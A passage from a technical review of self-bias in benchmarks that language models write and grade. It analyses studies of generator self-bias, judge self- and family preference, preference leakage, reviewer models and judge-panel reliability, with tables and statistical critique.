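1. Each generator lists topics and other features that the questions should cover. Every generator then sees all the lists, merges them and writes questions from the result.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. All the generators answer the question. The original writer compares their answers and reasoning, then sets the final key.
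4. A program combines the tests. It takes more questions from a test if the scores on it agree closely with the scores on the combined test, and it recalculates the shares until they settle.

These are the results with BenchMaker. The correlation is Pearson's, which compares the models' actual scores instead of their ranks.

| Task | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-made test |
|---|---|---|
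| Maths | 0.121 → 0.014 | 0.79 → 0.94 |
| Language understanding | 0.080 → 0.001 | 0.68 → 0.83 |
| Common sense | 0.110 → 0.005 | 0.65 → 0.81 |

On average across these tasks and a second method of writing questions, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 and the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The correlation is an imperfect measure because some solvers had probably memorised parts of the human-made tests.

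Most of the reduction in self-bias comes from mixing tests from different generators. In maths, the first three steps lowered it only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests in equal shares then lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the shares brought it to 0.014. Dilution alone would produce nearly the same result, because with five generators only a fifth of the questions are a model's own, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.020.

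The third step, which targets the largest source of bias, corrected few keys. By o3-mini's assessment, the share of correct keys rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, so only about one wrong key in eight was corrected. A Silencer test can therefore have a wrong key for about one question in ten and still have almost no self-bias, because the errors no longer favour one generator much more than another.

Adjusting the shares has a weakness too, because it rewards agreement. If one generator writes a better test than the others and gets different results, the program takes fewer questions from it. The adjustment also needs several generators to work well. With three, it lowered self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030.

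### RankJudge and a change of generator

A more direct way to look for self-bias is to have a different model write the test and see whose rank changes. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a test of how well models judge conversations, so the models answering it are themselves judges.

Each item is a pair of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document. In one turn of one conversation, the generator plants one flaw, such as an evasive answer or a contradiction of something the assistant said earlier. The solver has to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw from a list of seven. It gets credit only if all three match the generator's plan.

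GPT-5.5 wrote and verified the 652 pairs in the published test. For comparison, Opus 4.7 wrote new pairs from the same pool of documents with the same instructions, and 107 were usable. Twenty-one models took both tests.

| Solver | Rank on GPT-5.5's pairs | Rank on Opus 4.7's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

The other 19 models hardly moved relative to one another. Only about eight of their 171 pairs changed order (Kendall correlation 0.906), and their Spearman correlation of 0.979 implies a typical shift of about one place. Shifts of five and eight places are large by comparison.

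The second set is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the gaps between the other models stayed about the same, GPT-5.5 lost about 200 rating points and Opus 4.7 gained about 200. On this scale, a 200-point gain would take a solver from getting half of a group of equally hard pairs right to about three quarters. Scaling up the published margins of error for 107 pairs makes GPT-5.5's fall borderline by itself, but Opus 4.7's rise is well beyond what chance would usually produce.

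The effect that Tang and colleagues call self-preference probably arises because a model interprets each flaw the same way when it writes and when it judges. Self-preference seems the wrong explanation because the same generator writes both conversations in a pair, so a judge that favours its own style has no reason to prefer either one. If an answer buries its main point under side details, one model may label it disorganized and another evasive, and the key records the generator's label. When Tang and colleagues checked 120 of GPT-5.5's pairs by hand, they found 17 with ambiguous or wrong labels.

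GPT-5.5 still verified Opus 4.7's pairs, so the experiment measures only what GPT-5.5 gained from writing the questions. Its total advantage from both writing and verifying could be larger.

### AutoBaxBuilder and uninvolved models

von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, also built a test twice with different models, but found no systematic bias. Their system generates programming tasks in which the solver writes the server side of a web application. One set of tests checks whether the application works, and a set of exploits then tries to break into it.

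GPT-5 wrote the first 40 tasks, along with their tests and exploits. It tried these out on draft solutions from itself, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder. The system keeps an exploit only if it succeeds on one version of the application and fails on a repaired version. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote another 40 tasks in the same way, with draft solutions from itself, Llama 3.3, Codestral and Grok 4.

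Six models that had no part in writing either set were tested on both. Von Arx and colleagues fitted a line through these six models' scores to show how scores on one set normally correspond to scores on the other, which allows for one set being harder. If the builders had an advantage on their own tasks, the first group would tend to fall on one side of the line and the second group on the other. Neither group showed this tendency. The models also ranked similarly on the two sets, with Spearman correlations of 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that was working and secure.

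This result is decent evidence against a large bias, but it is weak evidence about generators in general because only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote tasks. The other six builders only supplied draft solutions.

The uninvolved models aren't fully independent either. Five of the six (two Claude models, two Qwen models and GPT-4o) come from developers with a model in GPT-5's group, and the sixth is Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's tasks favoured all of these families, the line would shift and hide part of the effect.

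The comparison also can't detect a small bias. Each solver attempts every task in 14 programming frameworks, which gives 560 results per set. Even if all 560 were independent, the difference between two scores near 70% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The real margin is wider because the 14 versions of a task share most of their difficulties.

### AutoCodeBench, stage by stage

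*AutoCodeBench* used only DeepSeek models to build its programming problems. DeepSeek-V3 wrote them, a small DeepSeek model filtered out the easy ones, and DeepSeek-R1 critiqued the rest. The developers hoped that the filter would partly offset any favouritism, since it removes problems that a DeepSeek model finds easy. They then tracked five solvers' scores through the stages on a sample of 3,600 problems. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

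| Solver | All problems | Easy ones removed | After R1's criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1 | 25.7 | 31.6 |
| o3 | 46.4 | 28.1 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9 | 17.1 | 22.0 |

Removing easy problems lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 21.4 points and o3's by 18.3, which moved V3 from third place to fourth. R1's criticism then raised R1's own score by 7.5 points, slightly more than it raised Gemini's and o3's, but the Qwen model gained the most in proportion to its previous score. The developers conclude that the process probably favours DeepSeek models a little.

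The table shows only what the filters did, because any advantage V3 gained by writing the problems is already in the first column. The developers would need a second set of problems from another generator to measure that advantage.

### Higher grades for OpenAI answers

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) separates bias in the model that writes a test from bias in the model that grades it. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a family effect in grading. In their system, eight models take turns writing a question with a reference answer. The other seven answer it, and every model grades all the answers except its own.

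On programming questions, the three OpenAI models gave answers from their own family an average score of 79.9 out of 100 and all other answers 70.9. For the two DeepSeek models, the difference was 0.85 points and not statistically significant. Guo and colleagues note that the OpenAI models may simply have written better answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) gives the same warning about such comparisons.

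The published averages imply that graders from other developers also scored OpenAI's answers about 7 points higher than the rest. This suggests that most of the 9-point gap is due to quality and only about 2 points are specific to the OpenAI graders.

No model in the league answers its own question, which prevents direct generator self-bias. Models could still have an advantage on questions written by others in their family, and two of the seven questions that each OpenAI model answers come from other OpenAI models.

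### Why the results differ

Whether a generator has a clear advantage probably depends mainly on where the answer key comes from. The best evidence is Silencer's breakdown, in which the models gained 0.092 in maths from writing the answer key to someone else's questions, but only 0.025 from writing questions that o3-mini then reworded and answered.

The other experiments fit this explanation. In RankJudge, the generator's plan determines which label is correct, and the verifier has access to that plan. AutoBaxBuilder's generator also writes the tests, but running them on code from four developers can expose mistakes that GPT-5 would miss on its own. DeclineCraft's generator had no visible advantage either, and its beliefs don't affect the abstention score.

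The type of task could also matter, and these studies can't separate its effect from that of the answer key's source. A program can test whether code works but not whether an answer is evasive. Researchers could separate the two effects by grading the same programming solutions twice, first by running them and then by using the generator's judgement of whether they work. If the generator's advantage appeared only in the second set of grades, it would come from the key.

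AutoBaxBuilder's result may not conflict with Silencer's. If running the code removed all the bias from wrong answer keys, only the effects of topic and style would remain. In Silencer's maths tests, these add up to about 0.045, or roughly 3 percentage points where the average score is 70%. AutoBaxBuilder could easily miss an advantage of that size. RankJudge found its effect with far fewer items because the effect was much larger.

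### Solvers trained on the generator's output

The simplest precaution is to test only solvers from model families that wrote none of the questions. This removes the most direct advantage, but a solver from another company may still have learned the generator's errors by training on its output.

In the earlier example, model A's 100-question test has ten wrong answers in its key. Suppose another company trains model C partly on A's answers, and C repeats six of the ten errors but answers everything else correctly. C should score 94. On A's key it scores 96, because it gets credit for the six shared errors and loses credit for the four questions that it gets right and A gets wrong. Model B, which answers every question correctly, scores 90. C therefore ranks above B, although B is more accurate and A and C come from different companies.

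One of Silencer's seven generators, DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, has ties to two model families because it is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on output from R1. *AutoCodeBench* warns that bias becomes harder to measure as models from different families keep learning from one another.

Self-bias is harder to detect when models share errors, because most of these measures compare a model with its peers. If all the reference models share A's ten errors, they all get credit for them on A's test. A's measured self-bias is then zero, even though ten answers in the key are wrong. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* acknowledges this limit for its own measure, which also relies on peer models.

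Mixing generators doesn't remove errors that they all share, so catching those still takes a key from an outside source.

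## Measuring whether judges favour their own family

When answers are short and the judge has a correct answer key from an outside source, it has little discretion in grading. It has much more when it grades an essay or medical advice, and it may favour its own answers (self-preference) or those of other models in its family (family preference). Higher scores for its own family don't prove favouritism, because the family's answers may be better.

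Suppose judge A gives its own family's answers an average of 8 out of 10 and family B's answers an average of 7. People then grade the same answers:

| Graders | A's answers | B's answers | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| People, if A is merely lenient | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| People, if A is biased | 7 | 7 | 0 |

In both cases, judge A scores its own family one point higher than it scores B's family and one point higher than people score A's family. Neither comparison alone is enough to detect the bias. That requires comparing the judge's scores for both families with the human scores for both.

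Early studies mostly made one comparison or the other. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that judges tended to favour their own answers, longer answers and answers in certain positions. That year, Koo and colleagues (*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*) and Liu, Moosavi and Lin (*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*) counted how often models scored their own outputs above others'. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*) linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*) linked it to higher scores for text that is more predictable to the judge.

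### A regression with human scores

*Play Favorites* makes both comparisons at once. It models the score that judge *j* gives an answer as

score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ*S* + γⱼ·own + λ·family + η + ε

- *S* is the average human score for the answer, and βⱼ is how strongly the judge's scores follow it.
- δⱼ is the judge's general leniency, which applies to every answer.
- γⱼ is self-preference. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
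- λ is family preference. "Family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
- α is a constant, η adjusts for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain.

For example, suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge will score its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

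The data consist of answers from nine models to 596 prompts, 5,364 in all. Three people scored each answer on six qualities, including completeness and logical correctness. The same nine models, from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families, then acted as judges.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The researchers treat a bias as real when its 90% confidence interval excludes zero, as it did for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

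The self-preference was small, around 0.02 when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. But a bias of that size could decide whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher.

An effect this small could partly come from noise in the human scores. All three people agreed 81% of the time, but most scores were high, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28 out of 1. Noise makes the regression give human scores too little weight, so it doesn't fully correct for quality. If noise halved that weight, a model whose answers were truly 0.04 better would seem to favour itself by 0.02. This could help explain why two of the strongest models showed positive bias and one of the weakest showed negative bias. It explains less well why Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of older, weaker Claude models. The main results also held when judges from other families supplied the reference scores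 instead of people.

### Same answers, different judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge, so its main estimate doesn't need human scores. The panel has two sizes of model from each of four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each prompt, one judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge graded its own answers, so the experiment measures only family preference.

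An answer gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 on average and the other families' answers 0.460, so it seems to favour Qwen by 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, so it seems impartial. These differences mostly reflect how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two. Comparing judges on the same family's answers gives a very different picture:

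| Family | Score from its own judge | Average from the other three judges | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 (0.056–0.111) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 (0.050–0.103) |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 (0.050–0.102) |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 (0.007–0.060) |

The Yi judge favours its family as much as the Qwen judge does. The average favouritism over the four families is 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

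Awuni and colleagues then checked whether other differences between the answers could explain this. In a regression without controls, the family coefficient was 0.270. It rose slightly to 0.301 with controls for quality, length, stylistic similarity, the families involved and task type, which means a shared family increases the odds of a win by about 35%.

That measure of quality came from the panel's own votes, so two people also compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing their source. They agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched to the judges' verdicts. On those 248, adding the human verdict changed the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. If judges favoured their own family because its answers were better, the coefficient should have fallen. But the two people disagreed on a third of the pairs, so their verdicts are only a rough measure of quality, and differences in quality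 could still explain a small part of the effect.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. It fell to 0.037 without the Qwen judge and stayed between 0.071 and 0.091 when any other judge was left out. The judges were also very sensitive to order. Swapping the two answers reversed the verdict on 55.4% of pairs, and on 78.8% for Gemma. Random errors alone can't explain rates this high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time reverses itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. Reversed pairs count as ties, so they hide any family preference. On the remaining pairs the effect was 0.211, but many more of those pairs came from Qwen than from Gemma, so that figure isn't a fair estimate for the whole panel.

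### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, given the text before it. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probabilities that judges assigned to tokens in the first 400 characters of every answer. Judges predicted text from their own family much better than other text. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

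Adding this to the regression reduced the family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a fall of 61%. The remaining coefficient was still statistically significant (*p* = 0.006). The regression can't show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because models with similar training may agree about what makes a good answer and also write in similar ways. Familiarity would then correlate with the preference without causing it. Researchers could test the cause by rewording answers to make them more or less predictable without changing their quality.

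### Eight recent models on medical questions

Those judges are old and fairly small. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to self-preference in eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 questions that US doctors had asked at work, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which.

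All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18–1.26). The eight included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so newer models still show this bias. Revealing each answer's author to the judges reduced the effect by only 0.094 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Comparing how different judges rank the same answer controls for the answer's quality, but not for disagreements between judges about what is correct. A model that recommends drug X as the best treatment will also rank other answers recommending X highly, while judges that favour drug Y will rank those answers lower. If X is the wrong choice, this gives the model an unfair advantage even if it has no preference for its own writing.

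### Stronger judges aren't reliably fairer

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Three experts agreed with this sorting on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample.

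Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Its bias is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear bias.

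To measure skill at judging, Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Thirteen models chose correctly at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored 82%, but their biases were 2.4 and 22.6 points respectively.

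This is good evidence that a skilled judge can still be biased. We can't conclude much from it about whether more skill reduces bias, because the 13 models were each tested on 100 pairs and scored between 81% and 87%, which is too close together to rank them.

The baseline also doesn't remove the effect of a judge's preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. Suppose a judge always prefers answers with bullet points and is the only model that uses them. It will choose its own answer every time, while its baseline will be at most about 50%. It would seem to have a bias of about 50 points or more, even if it would rate another model's bullet points equally highly. The solver would still benefit unfairly, but the remedy would be to correct for style.

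The direction of a model's bias can also depend on the test. GPT-4o favoured itself in *Play Favorites*, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, found that it rated its own answers 38% below the average rating from other judges. GLM-4-Flash rated its own answers 90% above the other judges' average. These are percentages of Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses and have an arbitrary zero point, so the directions mean more than the sizes. An evaluator should therefore measure a judge's bias on the test in question rather than rely on a published score.

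### Warranted preference and honest mistakes

When a program can check the answers, researchers can tell whether a judge was right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on competition maths, exam questions and short programs.

Most self-preference in strong models was warranted. On maths pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer, and Llama 3.3 70B was right 95.2% of the time. On exam questions and programs, the two models were right between 81% and 89% of the time when they chose their own answers.

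The same judges did badly when their own answers were wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B's maths answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both results can be true because Qwen was rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. It has then chosen its own answer 99 times, and 95 of those 99 choices, or 96%, were right.

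Even the 86% doesn't establish favouritism, because a model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may well repeat it when judging, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse, and asked the judge to compare again. They define self-preference as the judge's probability of voting for its own answer minus its probability of voting for the replacement.

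| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Competition maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | Programming | 41.0% | 8.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons repeating four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. In the GPT-4 row, which repeats the summary experiment of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, the apparent self-preference turned negative.

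This is a strong reply to studies that report only how often a judge wrongly chooses itself, but it doesn't show that self-preference is negligible. On competition maths, the average reduction was 99%, but that average counts judges whose result turned negative as reductions of more than 100%. For Qwen2.5-72B the reduction was 63%, which left a large bias of 20 points. That figure comes from only 20 questions, but the result on 50 exam questions is almost the same. A judge might also vote for its own wrong answer because it rates that answer as correct, not because it wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results.

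The control also doesn't contradict Awuni and colleagues, who already compare different judges on identical answers. It mainly corrects claims about why a judge gives a relative a high score. If a judge passes a relative's wrong answer because both models misunderstood the question, the score is still too high. Using a judge from another family can help with favouritism, and also with this error if the new judge doesn't share the misunderstanding.

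Asking the judge to reason before its verdict works less reliably. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced wrong votes for the judge's own answers, but Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results once they added their control, with some Qwen judges becoming more biased. Yang and colleagues had more success by asking judges to pick separate winners on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict. This reduced bias in four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average.

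### Solvers trained on the judge's output

Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a solver, possibly from another company, because that solver learned from the judge's output. *Preference Leakage* tested this with small models trained on the judges' text. It found a large bias when the judges were GPT-4o and Gemini, but almost none when they were GPT-4o and Llama.

The experiment compared two judges on the same trainee, so better answers from one trainee can't explain the bias. If the two judges give a trainee an average win rate of 50%, even the lower of the two GPT-4o and Gemini averages means that the trainee's own teacher gives it a win rate nearly 24 points higher than the other judge does. That gap is more than three times the average family preference Awuni and colleagues found. The experiments differ in their models and their treatment of ties, so the ratio is only a rough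 guide. But a larger effect would make sense, because a model trained to reproduce a judge's text probably writes more like that judge than an ordinary model from the judge's family does.

Excluding judges from the solver's own company won't prevent this. Developers often don't disclose whose output they trained on, but an evaluator who can read a judge's token probabilities can look for solvers whose answers the judge assigns unusually high probability. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording these probabilities to check for family preference, and the same record could reveal a solver trained on the judge's output. A high probability would be a reason to try another judge but not proof of leakage, since plain, conventional prose is also easy to predict.

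### Adding a judge from another family

An evaluator can have a second model review a judge's work instead of replacing the judge. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested this kind of review by adding misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. Each cue was a sentence that pushed the model towards one option, for example by claiming that most people or leading experts chose it. The reviewer saw the question, the cue, and the first model's reasoning and answer, then gave the final answer. It received no warning about bias.

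The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with 200 questions for each cue. In the distraction condition, the cue is an irrelevant remark. In the last column, the user states a preferred answer.

| Set-up | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Distraction | User's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reviewed by Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
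| Qwen2.5-72B, reviewed by GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reviewed by GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reviewed by Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a reviewer from the same family recovers only a fraction of what an outside reviewer can, and that the best outside reviewer depends on the cue. The evidence for the second conclusion is much better, because it rests on large differences that are well beyond chance. GPT-4o raised accuracy by 16 points when the cue was expert opinion but didn't help when the cue was the user's preference. GLM-5 raised accuracy by 23.5 points on the user-preference cue.

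The family comparison isn't fair. The outside reviewers checked a 72B model, while the Qwen reviewer checked a much smaller one, and it still did better than GPT-4o on the user's preference. A fair test would give the same Qwen2.5-72B answers to reviewers of similar strength from inside and outside the family.

The Kimi results are also odd. Kimi alone got 87.5% right with the majority cue and Qwen alone got 83.0%, so Kimi would have scored above 80% by ignoring Qwen's answers or by copying all of them. It scored 40%, so it must have overturned many correct answers or often failed to give a readable one. A technical fault seems at least as likely as a real weakness at reviewing.

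Wang and colleagues then built a selector that chooses the reviewer by type of cue. On questions held back for testing, it averaged 88.4%, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o and 80.5% for no review. Using the selector requires knowing in advance which kind of cue a question contains, and an evaluator often won't know this.

Replacing the judge could be simpler. Kimi-K2.5 alone averaged 88.6% over the four cues on the full set of questions, about the same as the selector, and using it doesn't require identifying the cue. The case for a reviewer is therefore strongest when an evaluator can't change the original judge, which is the situation Wang and colleagues had in mind.

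## CoEval and the reliability of mixed judge panels

An evaluator who doesn't trust a single judge can have several models grade every answer and average their scores. CoEval, a system from June 2026, does this without human labels. A pool of models takes turns as generator, solver and judge, and the evaluator can drop judges made by the solver's own company. Averaging works well only when the judges make different mistakes, because a mistake they all make stays in the average.

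### From one sentence to a ranking

CoEval needs only a short description of the task, such as "given two or more co-administered drugs and a patient context, assess the interaction".

1. The generator lists the features that questions should vary in, such as the severity of the interaction or the patient's condition.
2. It writes a rubric for the task.
3. For each combination of features, it writes a question and a reference answer.
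4. The solvers answer the questions.
5. The judges score every answer against the rubric, and a program converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

None of these steps checks the finished questions, some of which are odd. One sample question describes a pregnant woman taking lamotrigine for bipolar disorder along with oral contraceptives. The two drugs interact, but a pregnant woman has little reason to take contraceptives. The program had picked "pregnancy" as the patient's condition, and the generator had to include it.

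By default, an answer's score is the plain mean over the panel of judges *J*:

*s̄* = (1/|*J*|) Σⱼ *s*ⱼ

Apartsin and Aperstein also offer a weighted version:

- Judge weight: *w*ⱼ ∝ *r̄*ⱼ, where *r̄*ⱼ is judge *j*'s average agreement with the rest of the panel. The weights add up to 1.
- Item weight: *d*ᵢ ∝ Varₘ(*s*ₘᵢ), the variance of the solvers' scores on item *i*.
- Score of solver *m*: Σᵢ *d*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *s*ₘᵢⱼ, divided by the sum of the item weights.

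Suppose three judges have average agreements of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with the others, and score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The plain mean is 0.63. Weighting each score by its judge's agreement gives 0.80, because the judge that gave 0.2 has the least weight. If every solver scores the same on a question, the question has no variance and gets no weight.

Neither weight depends on the correct answer, so CoEval doesn't need labels. But this also means a judge's weight can fall because it is right when the others are wrong.

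### When another judge lowers reliability

A panel's reliability is a number, normally between 0 and 1, for how consistent its average score is. The Spearman–Brown formula calculates it from the number of judges *k* and the mean correlation *r* between pairs of judges:

*R* = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* stays the same, more judges always help. With *r* at 0.5, two judges have a reliability of 0.67 and four have 0.80. In CoEval's experiment, though, reliability fell as the panel grew. Solving the formula for *r* gives *R*/(*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*), which shows why:

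| Judges | Reliability | Implied mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

For the mean correlation to fall from 0.54 to 0.21, the third judge's correlation with the first two must have averaged only about 0.05, so its scores were almost unrelated to theirs. An average of about 0.39 would have kept reliability at 0.70.

Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that a panel's composition matters more than its size. The arithmetic supports this, but they started with the two judges that agreed most, so the mean correlation was almost certain to fall as they added others. Reliability also measures only agreement, so two judges that both reward a confident tone would look very reliable.

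### Thirteen models in order

To check the rankings against the truth, Apartsin and Aperstein ranked 13 models, from GPT-4o down to Llama 3.2 1B, on science questions with known answers. These are the correlations with the true ranking:

| Method | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Judge weights only | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Item weights only | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Both weights | 0.95 | 0.87 |
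| Plain mean, with a random judge added | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Both weights, with a random judge added | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The plain mean put about nine of the 78 pairs of models in the wrong order, roughly four more than the weighted score. Nearly half the questions got almost no weight, mostly because the solvers' scores on them hardly differed. The random judge got a weight of 0.00.

This is good evidence that the weights can remove noise, but the task was easy. The models differed widely in ability, and the questions came from existing tests with exact answers, so the result is weak evidence about CoEval's own questions.

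The weights helped much less on 900 pieces of code and summaries. Here Apartsin and Aperstein compared the judges' scores with automatic measures of how closely each output resembled a reference. The judges' correlations ranged from −0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.31 for Claude Haiku. The plain mean had 0.238 and the judge-weighted mean 0.246. Haiku alone did better than the panel, though an evaluator without labels couldn't have known that in advance. (Resemblance to a reference is a crude measure of quality, so the low correlations may not be the judges' fault.)

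A panel of three stronger models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) graded 573 answers to science questions and gave the same verdict on every one. Apartsin and Aperstein call this "genuine independent convergence" on objective correctness. But the published scores and correlation imply that all three judges failed the same eight answers that matched the key and passed the same five that didn't. Some of these 13 discrepancies may come from faults in the key or in the matching. Either way, the second and third judges added no information, and this panel provides no evidence that judges from different companies err independently.

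### Length bias

Apartsin and Aperstein used the correlation between an answer's length and its score to measure preference for longer answers in a panel of four fairly weak judge models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave longer answers lower scores (−0.177), while SmolLM2, with only 1.7 billion parameters, gave them higher scores (0.234). The four judges' correlations averaged 0.153 in absolute value. The panel's mean score had a correlation of only 0.010 with length (95% interval −0.039 to 0.057).

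The biases happened to cancel because the stronger OpenAI judges in this panel penalised length and the small open models rewarded it. This conflicts with the reliability result, because an evaluator who keeps only the judges that agree most could easily end up with judges that share a length bias.

A correlation of zero isn't always the right target either, since a longer answer may be better. A cleaner test would be to pad answers without adding content and see whether their scores change. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled experiments on a related task that models' judgments of whether a passage is relevant can be highly sensitive to its length and surface wording. If most models react to length in the same way, averaging their scores won't remove the effect.

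### A small model that memorised the test

CoEval writes new questions for each run so that solvers can't have memorised them. To show why this matters, Apartsin and Aperstein trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 200 public science questions and compared it with GPT-4o mini:

| Solver | The 200 public questions | 100 fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before this training | 62.5% | 53% |
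| Qwen2.5-0.5B after this training | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The small model beat GPT-4o mini by 15.5 points on the public questions. After training, it scored 26 points higher on the public questions than on the fresh ones. The gap was already about 10 points before training, so Apartsin and Aperstein attribute the other 16 points to memorisation.

The inflated score is clear, but the claim that fresh questions restored the correct order is weaker, because a 7-point lead on 100 questions could easily be chance.

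Apartsin and Aperstein also compared 400 generated items with 491 public ones and found no 13-word sequence in common, but this check would not detect paraphrases.

### Judges that were also candidates

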